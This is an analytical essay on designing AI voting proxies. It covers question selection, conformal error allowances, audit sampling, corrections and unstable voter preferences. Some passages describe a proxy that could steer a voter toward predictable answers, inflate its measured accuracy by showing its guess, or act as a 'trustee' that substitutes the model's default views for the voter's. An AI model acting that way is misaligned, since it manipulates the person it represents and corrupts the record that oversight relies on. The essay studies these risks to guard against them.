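The training was essential, so a builder can't get the same benefit just by adding the formula to any language model. In a separate test on the game of twenty questions, Wang and colleagues had an ordinary, untrained model choose its questions by information gain. On the hardest targets, its accuracy was almost 15% lower than with random questions, presumably because its probabilities poorly predicted what it would learn. The opinion test was also easier than Ruth's case. The system had learned from other people's answers to the same pool of questions, but none of those people had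 answered a question about the data-centre measure.

A model can also write its own questions. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) tested this with GPT-4 and 388 participants, who spent up to five minutes explaining their preferences about online articles, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like. GPT-4 interviewed some of them by asking yes/no questions, asking open questions, or inventing examples for them to judge. Others wrote a description of their preferences unaided. GPT-4 then estimated how each person would judge new cases.

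The interviews led to better predictions than the written descriptions in six of ten comparisons, and in seven of ten on a measure that also rewarded learning quickly. Yes/no questions beat written descriptions in all three subjects. The moral question, which is the closest to politics, had too few participants to rule out chance.

One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu". If people can misstate their own rule about email addresses, Ruth may well misstate her principle about large projects. After she states the principle, a proxy can guard against this by asking her about a concrete case, such as the quarry, and lowering its confidence if her two answers conflict.

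### Tiring the voter

At 2 minutes a question, answering questions about 100 measures would take Ruth more than three hours, and proxies are supposed to save her that time. She might also start answering carelessly, which would make each further question less useful.

The rule can allow for this by treating each further interruption as a greater loss. Suppose voting without asking on five measures would have expected losses equivalent to 12, 7, 5, 2.5 and 2.2 minutes. If every question counts as a loss of 2 minutes, the proxy asks about all five. If the first question in a week counts as 2 minutes and each later one as a minute more than the last, it asks about only the first three. Grouping questions also reduces the loss. If 1.5 of the 2 minutes go on breaking off what the voter was doing and 0.5 on answering, five separate questions take 10 minutes, but five in one message take 4.

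Li and colleagues report that people found the interviews no more demanding than writing a description, and often less so. But those were single five-minute sessions with mostly paid participants, so they don't show how people would feel about a proxy that sends questions for years.

A proxy may also find what it needs without asking, such as in an old email where Ruth complained about power lines. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) mathematically models the choice between searching and asking for several AI agents that share one busy person. The model covers office tasks such as purchasing, not voting. Each agent lacks one piece of information, which may be in the records. It can search for it, ask the person or work on other parts of its task.

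When an agent has no other work left, the best policy depends on two thresholds, both counted in failed searches. The first is the number of failures after which the agent should ask. The second is the number after which it should stop searching while it waits for a reply. Each failure makes it less likely that the information is there at all. In one worked example, the chance that the next search succeeds starts at 30% and falls to 21% after one failure and 14% after two. After asking, the agent should keep searching as long as

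q(η + w/a) > c

Here q is the chance that the next search succeeds, c is now the burden of a search, η is the burden on the person of answering, w is the burden of each period of delay and a is the chance that the person is available in any period. In the example, the agent should stop after five failures. It should ask at once if the burden of notifying the person is at most 1.5 units, after three failures if it is 8 units and after six if it is 60.

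Wang and colleagues also prove that no method that scores each task separately can always put the waiting questions in the best order. An urgent question may belong first when two are waiting but not when a third arrives, if the proxy can probably answer the urgent one from the records but can't answer the others. In simulations, a policy that considered how pairs of tasks delay each other had average losses 18% to 31% lower than three common rules. For Ruth's proxy, this suggests asking her about measures where her records don't indicate her view, even if another measure matters slightly more.

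The model assumes, though, that a successful search gives the right answer. An email about power lines is only a clue to how Ruth would vote on data centres, so a proxy that treated it as conclusive could be confident in a wrong prediction.

### Steering the answer

Whoever chooses the questions can influence the replies. If a proxy asks Ruth about her electricity bill just before the data-centre measure, she may say yes, but if it first asks about the county's tax revenue, she may say no. In the TrueDot poll described earlier, the answer options alone greatly changed how many people said data centres had influenced their vote.

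Small wording effects can matter if many proxies ask the same question. In the earlier example, 52% of a county's 100,000 voters favour the pause. If proxies consult 40,000 of those voters and the question's wording moves 5% of the people consulted from yes to no, the vote is tied.

The steering can be unintentional. Li and colleagues cite earlier work on how machine-learning systems can shift people's behaviour in ways that make it easier to predict. If a builder rewards a proxy only for accurate predictions, it could end up asking Ruth questions that nudge her towards a predictable position.

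Li and colleagues looked for such an influence by comparing how interviewed and uninterviewed participants judged the same new cases, and they saw none. That is the best evidence here against the objection, but with about 30 uninterviewed people in each subject, the comparison could easily miss a shift of ten points on any one case. Participants also reported that the interviews raised considerations they hadn't thought of. If a question makes Ruth think about electricity bills for the first time and she changes her mind, her reply doesn't show whether she is better informed or was led.

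A proxy that doesn't ask can also skew the vote, because it votes on its own guess, with whatever lean the model has. A builder can reduce the influence of a question by showing the ballot text before anything else and letting Ruth answer in her own words. The builder can also give two randomly chosen groups different wordings and compare the replies. With about 800 people in each group, a difference of five percentage points would be twice the standard error, so it would be unlikely to arise by chance. The test can show whether the wording matters but not which version is fair, so the builder should publish both versions and let voters and campaigners on each side object before the proxies use either.

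## How should corrections change how often the proxy asks?

When the proxy asks Ruth about a measure, her reply settles that vote and also shows whether the proxy would have guessed right. Schneier and Sanders, in their AI Frontiers essay, suggest a design in which the proxy guesses her answer to a real or invented policy question and then checks the guess with her. The proxy learns from her corrections how often it needs to consult her, and Ruth learns how far she can rely on it. Because people differ in how many mistakes they will tolerate, each person could also choose how often the proxy consults them.

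The essay leaves open how strongly the builder should make the proxy react to a single correction. A proxy that reacts too little will repeat its mistakes, while one that reacts too much will ask Ruth too many questions after every bad guess.

### What a correction can change

Suppose the proxy guesses that Ruth would let homeowners turn garages into flats, and she replies that she would vote no. The builder can update the proxy's estimate of her views from this reply, so that it predicts less support from her for similar measures. The builder can also lower the estimated accuracy of the proxy's guesses on housing, or raise the confidence it needs before it votes without asking her.

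The right response depends on why the guess was wrong. If Ruth turned against garage flats after a neighbour built one, the proxy should give less weight to her older answers on the subject, but it may still predict her other housing votes as well as before. If the proxy misread what a yes vote would do, her views haven't changed, but its guesses on every topic may be wrong. Low and colleagues, who built the deliberation website Habermolt, suggest asking users whether the agent misunderstood them or they have changed their minds, and treating the two cases differently.

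The builder should also avoid counting one error twice. If a wrong guess both lowers the estimated accuracy and raises the threshold, the proxy may start asking much more often than the error justifies.

### A record for each topic

The simplest record is a count of right guesses, r, and wrong guesses, w, on each topic. These counts can define a beta distribution, Beta(r, w), which shows how plausible each level of accuracy is. Its mean is r/(r + w).

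Suppose the proxy's record on housing starts at Beta(8, 2), a mean of 80%. Ruth then answers four more housing questions, and the proxy's guess was right on one and wrong on three. The new record is

Beta(8 + 1, 2 + 3) = Beta(9, 5)

with a mean of 9/14, or 64%. If a wrong housing vote costs Ruth 8 minutes and a question costs her 2, the proxy should ask whenever its chance of being right is below 75%. Four replies have therefore moved it from voting alone on a typical housing measure to asking. The estimate is still rough, since there is about a 90% chance that the true accuracy lies between 43% and 83%.

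Old guesses may be weak evidence of how accurate the proxy is now. A builder can allow for this by halving both counts every year, which turns Beta(8, 2) into Beta(4, 1). The mean is still 80%, but the same four replies would now lower it to 5/9, or 56%.

It is harder to decide whether mistakes on housing should count against the proxy on schools. If its record on schools is also Beta(8, 2), its estimated accuracy there stays at 80% when the housing replies don't count and falls to 64% when they count in full. Counting each as a quarter of a reply gives Beta(8.25, 2.75), a mean of 75%. A builder can choose the fraction by looking at other voters' proxies. If proxies that do badly on housing also tend to do badly on schools, a correction on one topic should count for more on the other.

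The proxy has no record on data centres, so the builder has to take a starting estimate from other topics. The builder might use the 70% average from Ruth's rehearsal on hidden topics, but give it the weight of only two guesses, or Beta(1.4, 0.6). One wrong guess about data centres would then cut the estimate to 47%, and one right guess would raise it to 80%. Such large changes make sense when Ruth's first reply is the only direct evidence the proxy has.

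### Adjusting the error allowance

A builder can also skip the topic records and adjust the threshold directly. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, do this for conformal prediction, the method that uses the proxy's past error scores to decide which answers pass a cut-off. The ordinary method fixes the target error rate, α. Their version keeps a running error allowance, α(t), and changes it after each question:

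α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err)

Here err is 1 if Ruth's real answer failed to pass and 0 if it passed, and γ is the step size. If α = 0.1, γ = 0.05 and the allowance starts at 0.1, an error lowers the allowance to 0.055, and a correct guess raises it to 0.105. Nine correct guesses undo one error, so the allowance stays level when one guess in ten is wrong.

A lower allowance means a higher cut-off, so both answers pass more often and the proxy asks more often. With Ruth's 19 held-back answers, an allowance of 0.1 puts the cut-off at the 18th smallest score. After one error, the cut-off moves to the 19th. A second error in a row lowers the allowance to 0.01, which would put the cut-off at the 20th score, but there are only 19. Both answers then pass, and the proxy asks about the next eight measures until the allowance is high enough for it to vote again.

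Gibbs and Candès prove that the average error rate approaches the target whatever questions arrive, even if Ruth keeps changing her mind. The argument is short. If the allowance falls below zero, every answer passes, so no error can occur and the allowance rises. If it goes above one, no answer passes, so every question counts as an error and the allowance falls. The allowance therefore stays within fixed limits, which is possible only if the steps up and down nearly balance. Over T questions, the gap between the average error rate and the target is at most

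(0.9 + γ) / (γT)

when the allowance starts at 0.1. With γ = 0.05, this is 19 percentage points after 100 measures and 1.9 after 1,000. If Ruth faces 100 measures a year, she would wait ten years for the tighter figure. A smaller step keeps the allowance steadier but makes the wait longer. With the step of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used, the gap could still be 18 points after 1,000 measures.

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this guarantee as weaker than the usual one because it holds only on average over the whole stream of data. As with the ordinary method, the errors could all fall on one topic. If the proxy becomes very good at predicting Ruth's votes, the rule keeps raising the allowance, and the proxy votes more freely until it is wrong about 10% of the time again. If Ruth would rather keep the lower error rate, the builder should cap the allowance.

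Gibbs and Candès used the adaptive method to predict how much share prices would swing, and it worked for all 12 stocks they examined. During the 2008 financial crisis, the ranges from a fixed allowance failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae, while the adaptive ranges stayed close to the 90% target. But Gibbs and Candès had the right answer for every trading day, whereas Ruth's proxy learns the right answer only if she gives it.

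### Errors that nobody corrects

Most methods of this kind assume that the true answer arrives after every prediction, as *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) points out. But a proxy that gets Ruth's answer only when it asks gets no information about the errors it makes when it is confident enough not to ask.

If a builder treats every vote that Ruth doesn't correct as right, the allowance rises by 0.005 after each uncorrected vote. After 20 such votes it doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, even if many of them were wrong. With a higher allowance the proxy asks Ruth less often, so it receives fewer corrections and the allowance rises further.

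Leaving those votes out of the record doesn't solve the problem. Suppose all four of the new housing replies came from measures on which the proxy was unsure. One correct guess out of four shows that the proxy was right to ask, but it is little evidence of how accurate its confident guesses are. If the proxy is confident but has the two sides of the data-centre issue reversed, replies on other measures may never reveal the mistake, however many there are.

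In *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*, Gangrade, Kag and colleagues (2021) studied this situation mathematically, using a learner that finds out the right answer only when it declines to answer. They count refusals as unnecessary if they exceed the number made by the rule that, in hindsight, would have avoided all mistakes with the fewest refusals. Over T questions, the learner can limit its mistakes to about T^μ and its unnecessary refusals to about T^(1−μ), where the builder picks μ. Ignoring constants and slow-growing factors, 10,000 questions might bring 100 mistakes and 100 unnecessary refusals, or ten mistakes and 1,000 unnecessary refusals. They also prove that no method can improve on this trade-off as the number of questions grows.

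### Audit questions

To find confident errors, the proxy has to ask Ruth about some votes it is already confident about. Suppose it audits a random 10% of its confident votes, and 20% of its confident votes are wrong. Each vote then has a 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% chance of revealing an error, so the proxy finds the first one after 50 votes on average. If it casts 60 confident votes a year, that takes ten months.

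The audit rate changes how long this takes, but not how many questions Ruth has to answer:

| Share of confident votes audited | Votes until the first error is found | Wrong votes missed before then | Audit questions by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 19 | 5 |
| 10% | 50 | 9 | 5 |
| 25% | 20 | 3 | 5 |
| 50% | 10 | 1 | 5 |

Ruth needs five audit questions in every row because one confident guess in five is wrong. With a higher audit rate, she gets those questions sooner, so fewer wrong votes go through first. That is a good reason to audit heavily when the proxy is new or starts on a new topic, and to cut back once it has a good record. These figures are averages, and the actual results also depend on luck. At the 10% rate, there is a 36% chance of finding no error in the first 50 votes, and it takes 114 votes to have a 90% chance of finding one.

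The proxy should ask before the vote closes, so that Ruth's reply also corrects that vote. It has to randomly choose which confident votes to audit. If it audits only the ones that look most doubtful, it will find more errors per question, but it can't use those errors to estimate how often its other confident votes are wrong.

In selective sampling, the chance of asking is still random but falls as confidence grows. One such rule asks with probability

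b / (b + m)

where m is how far the proxy's confidence is above 50% and b is a number the builder chooses. With b = 0.05, the proxy asks about 33% of the measures on which it is 60% confident, 11% of those at 90% and 9% of those at 98%. Ruth answers fewer questions about easy measures, but no measure is completely exempt.

The builder then has to correct for the uneven sampling. Suppose the proxy asks about four of 40 confident guesses and finds one wrong, and asks about ten of 20 less confident guesses and finds four wrong. The raw error rate is 5/14, or 36%. But each confident reply stands for ten guesses and each of the others for two, so the better estimate is

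(1 × 10 + 4 × 2) / 60 = 30%

*Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) builds the same correction into the adaptive rule by dividing each step by the chance of seeing the answer. This calls for a small γ. If the proxy audits 10% of its votes and γ is 0.05, a single audited error cuts the allowance by 0.45, and the proxy would ask about everything for a very long time. With γ = 0.005, the same error cuts it by 0.045. When Zhao and colleagues tried a similar method on Amazon's share price, revealing the true price only 10% of the time, large steps could produce very wide ranges, while smaller steps kept the ranges narrow and their coverage close to the 90% target.

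Another test of the idea used a robot arm that had learned to wipe a line off a surface with straight strokes. When the person teaching it switched to a zigzag, the robot's measured uncertainty rose and it asked for help more often than a robot that used disagreement between predictors as its signal. This is a concept shift, like Ruth changing her mind about school levies. However, the change was easier to detect than Ruth's would be, because the teacher was present and could step in without being asked, while Ruth won't be watching her proxy vote.

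Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, study a situation closer to hers. Their system must either predict the answer or ask for it, and it never learns whether its predictions were right. Out of T questions, it asks about a randomly chosen share of 1/T^(1/3), which is 10% of 1,000 questions or 5% of 8,000. It uses each reply to work out how every possible cut-off would have done on that question, and gradually favours the cut-offs that would have done best.

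The method has a guarantee for any fixed sequence of questions, but the guarantee is loose for one voter. With six possible cut-offs and a 90% setting, the system is guaranteed to make a prediction and have the right answer pass the cut-off on at least 53% of 1,000 questions, on average. The figure reaches 86% only with a million questions. In practice the system did better. In one test, it sorted messages to a chatbot, including some that people had reworded to evade detection, into a safe category and 13 kinds of risk. It received the right answer for about 5% of the messages. Adaptive conformal inference, which received every answer, gave more precise predictions for the same reliability, but the gap was surprisingly small.

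Skalse and colleagues also prove that varying the audit rate from question to question can't improve on a fixed rate in the worst case. Selective sampling, which audits less when the proxy is more confident, helps if that confidence is a reasonable guide to accuracy. But a proxy that has the two sides reversed would audit least where it is most often wrong. A sensible compromise is to lower the rate as confidence rises but keep a minimum, such as 5% or 10%, for every topic.

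### Practising on simulated questions

Schneier and Sanders's proxy can also practise on invented questions, where a wrong guess does no harm. The builder can test it on questions about data centres months before the measure reaches the ballot.

A good score on practice questions may not carry over to real ballots, though. If the language model writes the questions, they are likely to cover arguments common in its training text, and the proxy may do better on them than on a measure shaped by a local dispute. Ruth may also answer differently when nothing depends on her reply. She won't have heard any campaigning about an invented measure, and she may not read it closely enough to notice who would pay for it.

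Real measures from other places probably make better practice questions. The proxy could show Ruth the text of one of the Maine measures that would pause data-centre building and ask how she would vote if it applied to her county. The builder should still check whether practice replies predict real ones, and give them less weight until evidence shows they do. If each practice reply counted as half a real one, the four housing replies would lower the proxy's estimated accuracy from 80% to 71%, rather than to 64% at full weight.

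### How often users correct a working system

Habermolt relies on its users to notice mistakes. Each agent looks for discussions to join on a schedule its user sets, and decides for itself whether its written memory of the user is sufficient. The site combines the agents' rankings of proposed statements to pick a winner, and recalculates the winner whenever a user edits something.

The agents are instructed to admit when the memory gives no clear signal on a topic, but the opinions they wrote from memory were more alike than those they wrote after an interview on the topic. Agents that users ran on their own systems, presumably with a wider range of language models, wrote equally similar opinions, so the similarity doesn't seem to come from one model. Opinions from agents with longer memories were slightly more alike. Low and colleagues think the models' own leanings may be replacing what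 the agents know about their users. The comparison can't show whether the agents misjudged their memories or wrote poor opinions from adequate ones.

Users can edit the memory, the opinions and the rankings at any time. The site also emails each user weekly about something their agent has done. A language model compares the agent's unreviewed actions with the stored memory, and the email leads with the action most likely to misrepresent the user. This is a sensible use of a busy person's attention, but, like the proxy's confidence, it can miss errors in the memory, because an opinion that follows a wrong memory will look safe. Adding one randomly chosen action to each email would help find such errors and let the site estimate how common they are.

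Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site, only eight had revised one. This doesn't show that the other 83 were satisfied, because most of them may never have looked at what their agent submitted. The two founders, Low and Duys, write that they added revision as an afterthought but came to see it as the most important part. In their experience, getting people to come back is at least as hard as representing them faithfully, partly because few people check what their agent did when the outcome won't change anything.

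Users' corrections were often about how strongly the agent had put things. One user changed a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. Others added a qualification or a second option that the agent had left out, and one complained that the text was too hard to understand. There were only 12 such exchanges, about half prompted by an email about actions the team had picked as risky, so they don't show how common each kind of mistake is. But they suggest that a yes/no correction can miss useful information. Ruth might agree with her proxy's vote on the pause but support it much less strongly than the proxy predicted, which would matter for the next, stricter measure.

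A correction didn't always fix the problem. When one user objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union, the agent's new draft conceded the point but still argued for a world government, and the user gave up. Editing the agent's memory also changes what it does in future discussions, but not the opinions it has already submitted in similar discussions. So for a voting proxy, a correction on one measure should trigger a review of any related votes that are still open.

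### The voter's trust in the proxy

Ruth will probably overestimate how reliable her proxy is before she first corrects it. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) reports a January 2025 experiment in which 300 Americans made choices about taking risks, waiting for money, sharing money and playing simple games. They then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus for accurate predictions.

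On average, people expected the AI to make choices similar to people's. They gave away 27 of 100 tokens and predicted the AI would give 32, but it gave 49. They bet 32 of 100 tokens on a risky gamble and predicted the AI would bet 36, but it bet only 12. Each person also tended to expect choices like their own. In the sharing task, someone who gave ten tokens more than another participant predicted, on average, that the AI would give about 3.5 more. People who used AI often were no better at predicting its choices.

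In the mathematical model that He and colleagues use, this mistake leads people to delegate too many decisions. If an AI always makes the choice that suits the average person, the harm to a user grows with the square of the distance between the user's preferences and the average. People who imagine that the AI's choice is 40% of the way from the average to their own expect only 0.6², or 36%, of the actual harm. Someone who would lose 10 minutes expects to lose 3.6, and may delegate when it isn't worth it. The AI in the experiment knew nothing about its user, so a proxy with 40 of Ruth's answers should match her more closely. But on data centres, where those answers help little, she may still assume that it would choose as she would.

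The builder can correct that impression by showing the proxy's record of mistakes by topic. "Nine of 14 right on housing, no record on data centres" is more useful to Ruth than an overall score of 85%. The record should also keep audit questions separate from those the proxy asked when it was unsure, because only the audits show how often its confident votes are wrong.

The record is reliable only if Ruth pays attention when she replies. Suppose the proxy shows her its guess and asks her to approve it. If 20% of the guesses are wrong, and she reads half of the requests and approves the rest unread, she will correct only 10% of the guesses. The record will then show 90% accuracy, so the proxy will ask her less often. A builder can test for this by sometimes hiding the guess until she has answered, as Chan and colleagues did in their survey experiment. If Ruth disagrees with 20% of the hidden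 guesses but corrects only 10% of the visible ones, she is approving about half of the errors.

A persuasive explanation could make people more likely to approve a vote without reading it properly. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 participants compared three AI advisors on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for family. The most popular advisor, chosen 40% of the time, argued from the participant's own values but recommended the option that seemed to conflict with them. People may welcome a fresh view when they are only asking for advice, and the study didn't measure whether anyone overlooked a mistake. Still, Ruth might be more willing to accept a wrong vote if the proxy explains it in terms of what she cares about.

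In the same study, participants considering new tasks refused to use any of the advisors in 12% of cases if the advisor would only be consulted, 27% if it would draft a message for them to check, and 38% if it would act for them. People with stronger priorities among their values were more likely to refuse advice and drafts, but there was no clear link between those priorities and refusing to let the AI act. The choices were hypothetical and none involved voting, but they suggest that a single consultation rate wouldn't suit everyone.

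Ruth can easily set her own tolerance for wrong votes, but showing that the proxy meets it takes time. If she accepts one wrong vote in ten, the builder needs 22 correct audited guesses in a row, as in the earlier calculation. If her neighbour accepts only one in 50, his proxy would need 114. With a 10% audit rate and 60 confident votes a year, collecting that many audits would take nearly four years for Ruth and 19 for her neighbour. Someone that strict would do better to cast his own votes and use the proxy only for advice.

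## What is a correct guess when the voter has no settled view?

A builder can count a proxy's mistakes only if the voter has a settled view to compare its guesses with. Ruth may not have one on the data-centre pause. She might say yes when her proxy asks on Monday and no when it asks on Thursday, without having learned anything in between. If the proxy had guessed yes, its builder would count that guess as correct on Monday and wrong on Thursday.

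### Answers made up on the spot

Zaller and Feldman (1992) argue in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* that most people don't have ready-made opinions on the questions pollsters ask. They assume that most people have reasons to favour each side of most issues, which they call "considerations", and that people answer a question by averaging whichever considerations come to mind. They also assume that which considerations come to mind depends partly on chance, but that recent thoughts are more likely to do so.

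In one example, a teacher emphatically wanted higher government spending because schools were in crisis. A month later, the same teacher wanted cuts because government had grown too big, and didn't mention schools.

Suppose Ruth has ten considerations about data centres, six for the pause and four against. If she answers from the first one that comes to mind, she will say yes 60% of the time, and any two of her answers will agree only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. If she weighs all ten equally, she will always say yes. A proxy that predicts yes would therefore match 60% of her quick answers and all of her considered ones.

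The order of questions can also change which considerations come to mind. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman describe, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States. The figure was 73% among those who first answered a question about letting American reporters into Russia. In other research they cite, earlier questions shifted answers by an average of 19 percentage points among people with mixed feelings about an issue they considered very important, but didn't shift other people's answers.

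Zaller and Feldman's evidence comes from a 1987 survey in which Americans answered questions about job guarantees, government services and aid to black Americans twice, a month apart. Half the respondents discussed the ideas in each question before answering it, and about three-quarters of this group showed some sign of being conflicted. The other half explained their answers afterwards. In that half, 87% to 96% of people whose remarks all favoured one side gave the same answer both times, depending on the issue. Only 50% to 59% of people whose remarks were evenly balanced did so, though there were at most 11 such people on any issue.

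However, conflicting remarks within a single interview hardly predicted whether someone's answer would change. People often saw one side of an issue in one interview and the other side in the next, as the teacher did. So if a proxy asks Ruth how sure she is, she may reply confidently even if she has no settled view.

Achen, Erikson and other political scientists blame noisy survey questions instead, and hold that people have stable "true attitudes". Averages over many answers are stable, which fits both this view and Zaller and Feldman's theory. In the latter, someone with 80% of her considerations on one side will favour that side on average, however much her individual answers vary. Question-order effects are harder to explain as random error, because they push many people's answers in the same direction.

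One of Zaller and Feldman's predictions was that prompting people to think before answering would make their answers more stable. It didn't, and less politically aware people became less consistent. They suggest the comparison was unfair because the version without the prompt let people with no interest in an issue opt out. They also accept that some people hold wholly consistent views, and Zaller later acknowledged that his model overlooks some attitudes that are harder to shape.

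Each account may fit different issues. Ruth has voted on school levies for years and may have a stable view that her replies reflect imperfectly. On data centres she may have only a mixture of considerations that could lead to different answers, and the builder has to decide which of those answers the proxy should predict.

### Four possible targets

Suppose a pollster phones Ruth on the day her electricity bill arrives, and she says she supports the pause. A week later she reads a page of arguments from each side, learns that a data centre's taxes could pay for a new school, and says she would vote no. By election day she has forgotten the school, and after passing a row of signs about electricity bills she votes yes. The pause passes by 73,000 votes to 27,000. Her proxy had predicted no:

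| What the proxy is meant to predict | What happened | The proxy's guess |
|---|---|---|
| The answer she gives at once | Yes | Wrong |
| Her answer after reading the arguments | No | Right |
| The vote she actually casts | Yes | Wrong |
| The collective outcome with her taking part | The pause passes whichever way she votes | Right |

Quick answers are the easiest to collect, and most tests of proxies use them. They are also the most easily swayed by chance events, such as getting a bill, and people sometimes use a survey to show support for their party instead of saying what they believe.

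The voter's answer after reading the arguments seems a better target for a proxy that gives advice. The plan for AI representatives of shareholders includes something similar as a later aim. But her answer depends on who chooses the arguments, and the 1987 survey suggests that extra thought may not make it stable.

Ruth's own vote seems the natural target for her proxy to predict, but it is hard to use because ballots are secret and the builder would have to rely on how she says she voted. Once the proxy votes for her, she no longer casts a vote to compare with the proxy's.

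The collective outcome is the target that Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) propose in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*. They compare what a group decides when its members take part with what it decides when AI representatives replace some or all of them. In simplified form, they measure

largest gap = max |expected payoff with the people − expected payoff with the representatives|

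where the maximum is over a chosen set of decision rules and ways of valuing the outcomes. The smaller the gap, the better the representatives. Jarrett and colleagues consider it too strict to require a copy of everything a person would say, because much of the wording may have no effect on the decision. Checking each reply separately is also too lenient, because small differences can build up over several rounds of discussion.

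Jarrett and colleagues tested the idea with groups of three to five people in the United Kingdom. Each person wrote an opinion on a political question, a language model drafted a joint statement, the participants criticised the draft, and the model revised it. They then trained other models to write the criticisms and tested them on new people and new questions. When these models replaced one participant or the whole group, participants' estimated agreement with the final statement fell little or not at all. The estimates came from another model, so the result still needs checking with people.

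Replacing a single participant was also an easy test. When an AI judge compared the final statements, even an untrained representative had only a modest effect, probably because the drafting model tended to ignore outlying criticisms. Replacing the whole group had a much larger effect.

The same problem is more extreme in a county vote. With 100,000 voters, a proxy that tossed a coin for Ruth would nearly always pass, because one vote rarely changes the result. The builder could add a decision rule under which her vote alone decides the outcome. The proxy would then have to match her vote, but the builder would again have to choose whether to count her quick answer, her considered answer or the vote she would cast. Jarrett and colleagues intend their representatives to simulate decisions, not to replace the people accountable for them.

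### Mirroring the voter or weighing her interests

A proxy could also try to vote for whatever would be best for Ruth, even if she would vote differently. Edmund Burke defended this kind of representation in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a representative owed them his judgement and would betray them if he sacrificed it to their opinion. Political theorists call such a representative a trustee, and they use the term delegate for one who does what the voters want.

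Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested both approaches with language models. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans. As a delegate, each model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how good a yes and a no would be for that person. In one version, it gave each option a score from 0 to 100 for each of six five-year periods, and the researchers added up the scores as

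U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + … + α⁵u₅

The trustee votes for the option with the higher total. If α is 1, the distant future counts as much as the present, and if α is small, the total depends mostly on the first few years.

For Ruth, a model might score the pause at 70 for the first five years and 50 for each later period, because she would avoid construction noise but lose tax revenue. It might score a no vote at 50 at first and 60 afterwards. With α = 0.5, the pause wins, about 118 to 108. With α = 1, it loses, 320 to 350. The builder could therefore reverse her vote by changing only α.

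On contested issues such as immigration and the minimum wage, giving more weight to the long term moved votes towards the model default:

| Model | Agreement with the default when mirroring | Agreement when weighing long-term interests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

Average support for more immigration, for example, rose from 59% to 92%. Imaginary Republicans changed the most: their agreement with the default rose from 19% to about 62%, while Democrats' agreement fell from 92% to 86%. Agreement rose by 22 points for people earning under $50,000 and by five points for those earning over $100,000.

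Fulay and colleagues also used five issues on which experts broadly agree, including vaccination, free trade and limits on carbon emissions. On these issues, the trustee's votes generally moved towards the expert view. Support for limiting emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. GPT-4o mini was an exception, largely because its scores on tariffs and genetically modified food depended on how the proposal was worded.

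The shift towards experts is weaker evidence of good judgement than it looks, because every model's default already agreed with the experts on all five issues. A model could have moved in that direction either by reasoning well about people's interests or by falling back on its default. The voters were also imaginary, so nobody could check whether the delegate predicted their votes correctly or the trustee served their interests.

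Experts have no comparable consensus on whether Ruth's county should pause data-centre building, so a proxy acting as her trustee might impose the model's default view on her in the name of her long-term interests. A proxy told to mirror her respects her choice better if she has made one, but if she hasn't, it may fall back on the same default.

### Choices that change on repetition

Asking Ruth may not reveal a view that a builder could mirror, because people can waver even on moral questions they have answered many times. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed, for example, in how long they had waited and how many years of life they would gain. Participants judged 60 pairs per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of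 the pairs came up repeatedly.

In the larger of two studies, which analyzed responses from 52 people, participants chose the patient they usually favored at least 99% of the time on pairs where nearly everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% of the time on controversial pairs. Someone who picks her usual option 86% of the time will give the same answer on two occasions about 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²), which lowers the retest ceiling for a proxy.

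Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. On one controversial pair, people spent an average of 13.7 seconds on answers that differed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds on the others. People wavered most when, by their own standards, the two patients scored about equally. The samples were small and the answers had no real consequences, so doctors or patients might behave differently.

The researchers also trained a separate model on each person's answers from each session. Two models of the same person agreed on 80% of all possible pairs, while models of two different people agreed on 73%. Models of an artificial chooser that followed a fixed rule agreed only 89% of the time, so part of the disagreement between a person's own models comes from having so few answers per session. But people's answers still differed between sessions more than they would have if people had followed a fixed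 rule.

Close calls reveal the most about where a person draws the line, but they also get the least stable answers, which is a problem for a proxy that picks the most informative questions. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) used simulated people to compare two methods of choosing informative questions with asking random ones. When answers were noisier on close calls but the person's underlying values stayed the same, the better method still learned faster than random questioning. When the values themselves varied from answer to answer, that method helped only if the variation was small. When values changed drastically and there were many features to consider, both methods did no better than random questioning, and sometimes worse, because they had relied on answers that were now out of date.

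Ruth's proxy might therefore repeat some questions and choose others at random. Repetition helps most when she has a fairly firm view. If she gives her usual answer 86% of the time, the majority of three independent replies will match it about 95% of the time. If she says yes 60% of the time, the majority will be yes just 65% of the time.

### When the guess shapes the answer

In Schneier and Sanders's design, the proxy guesses Ruth's answer and checks it with her. If she has no settled view, seeing the guess could influence her reply. Boerstler and colleagues cite an earlier kidney experiment in which people's answers varied with the feedback they received and its source. The guess also gives her one more thing to consider just before she answers.

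Suppose 100 voters have no settled view, and half would say yes if asked without seeing the proxy's guess. A proxy that guesses yes for all of them would be right 50% of the time. If seeing the guess changes the answer of 30% of those who would have said no, 65 people will now say yes. The proxy's measured accuracy rises to 65%, although it has no new information about any voter, and support for the policy rises by 15 points.

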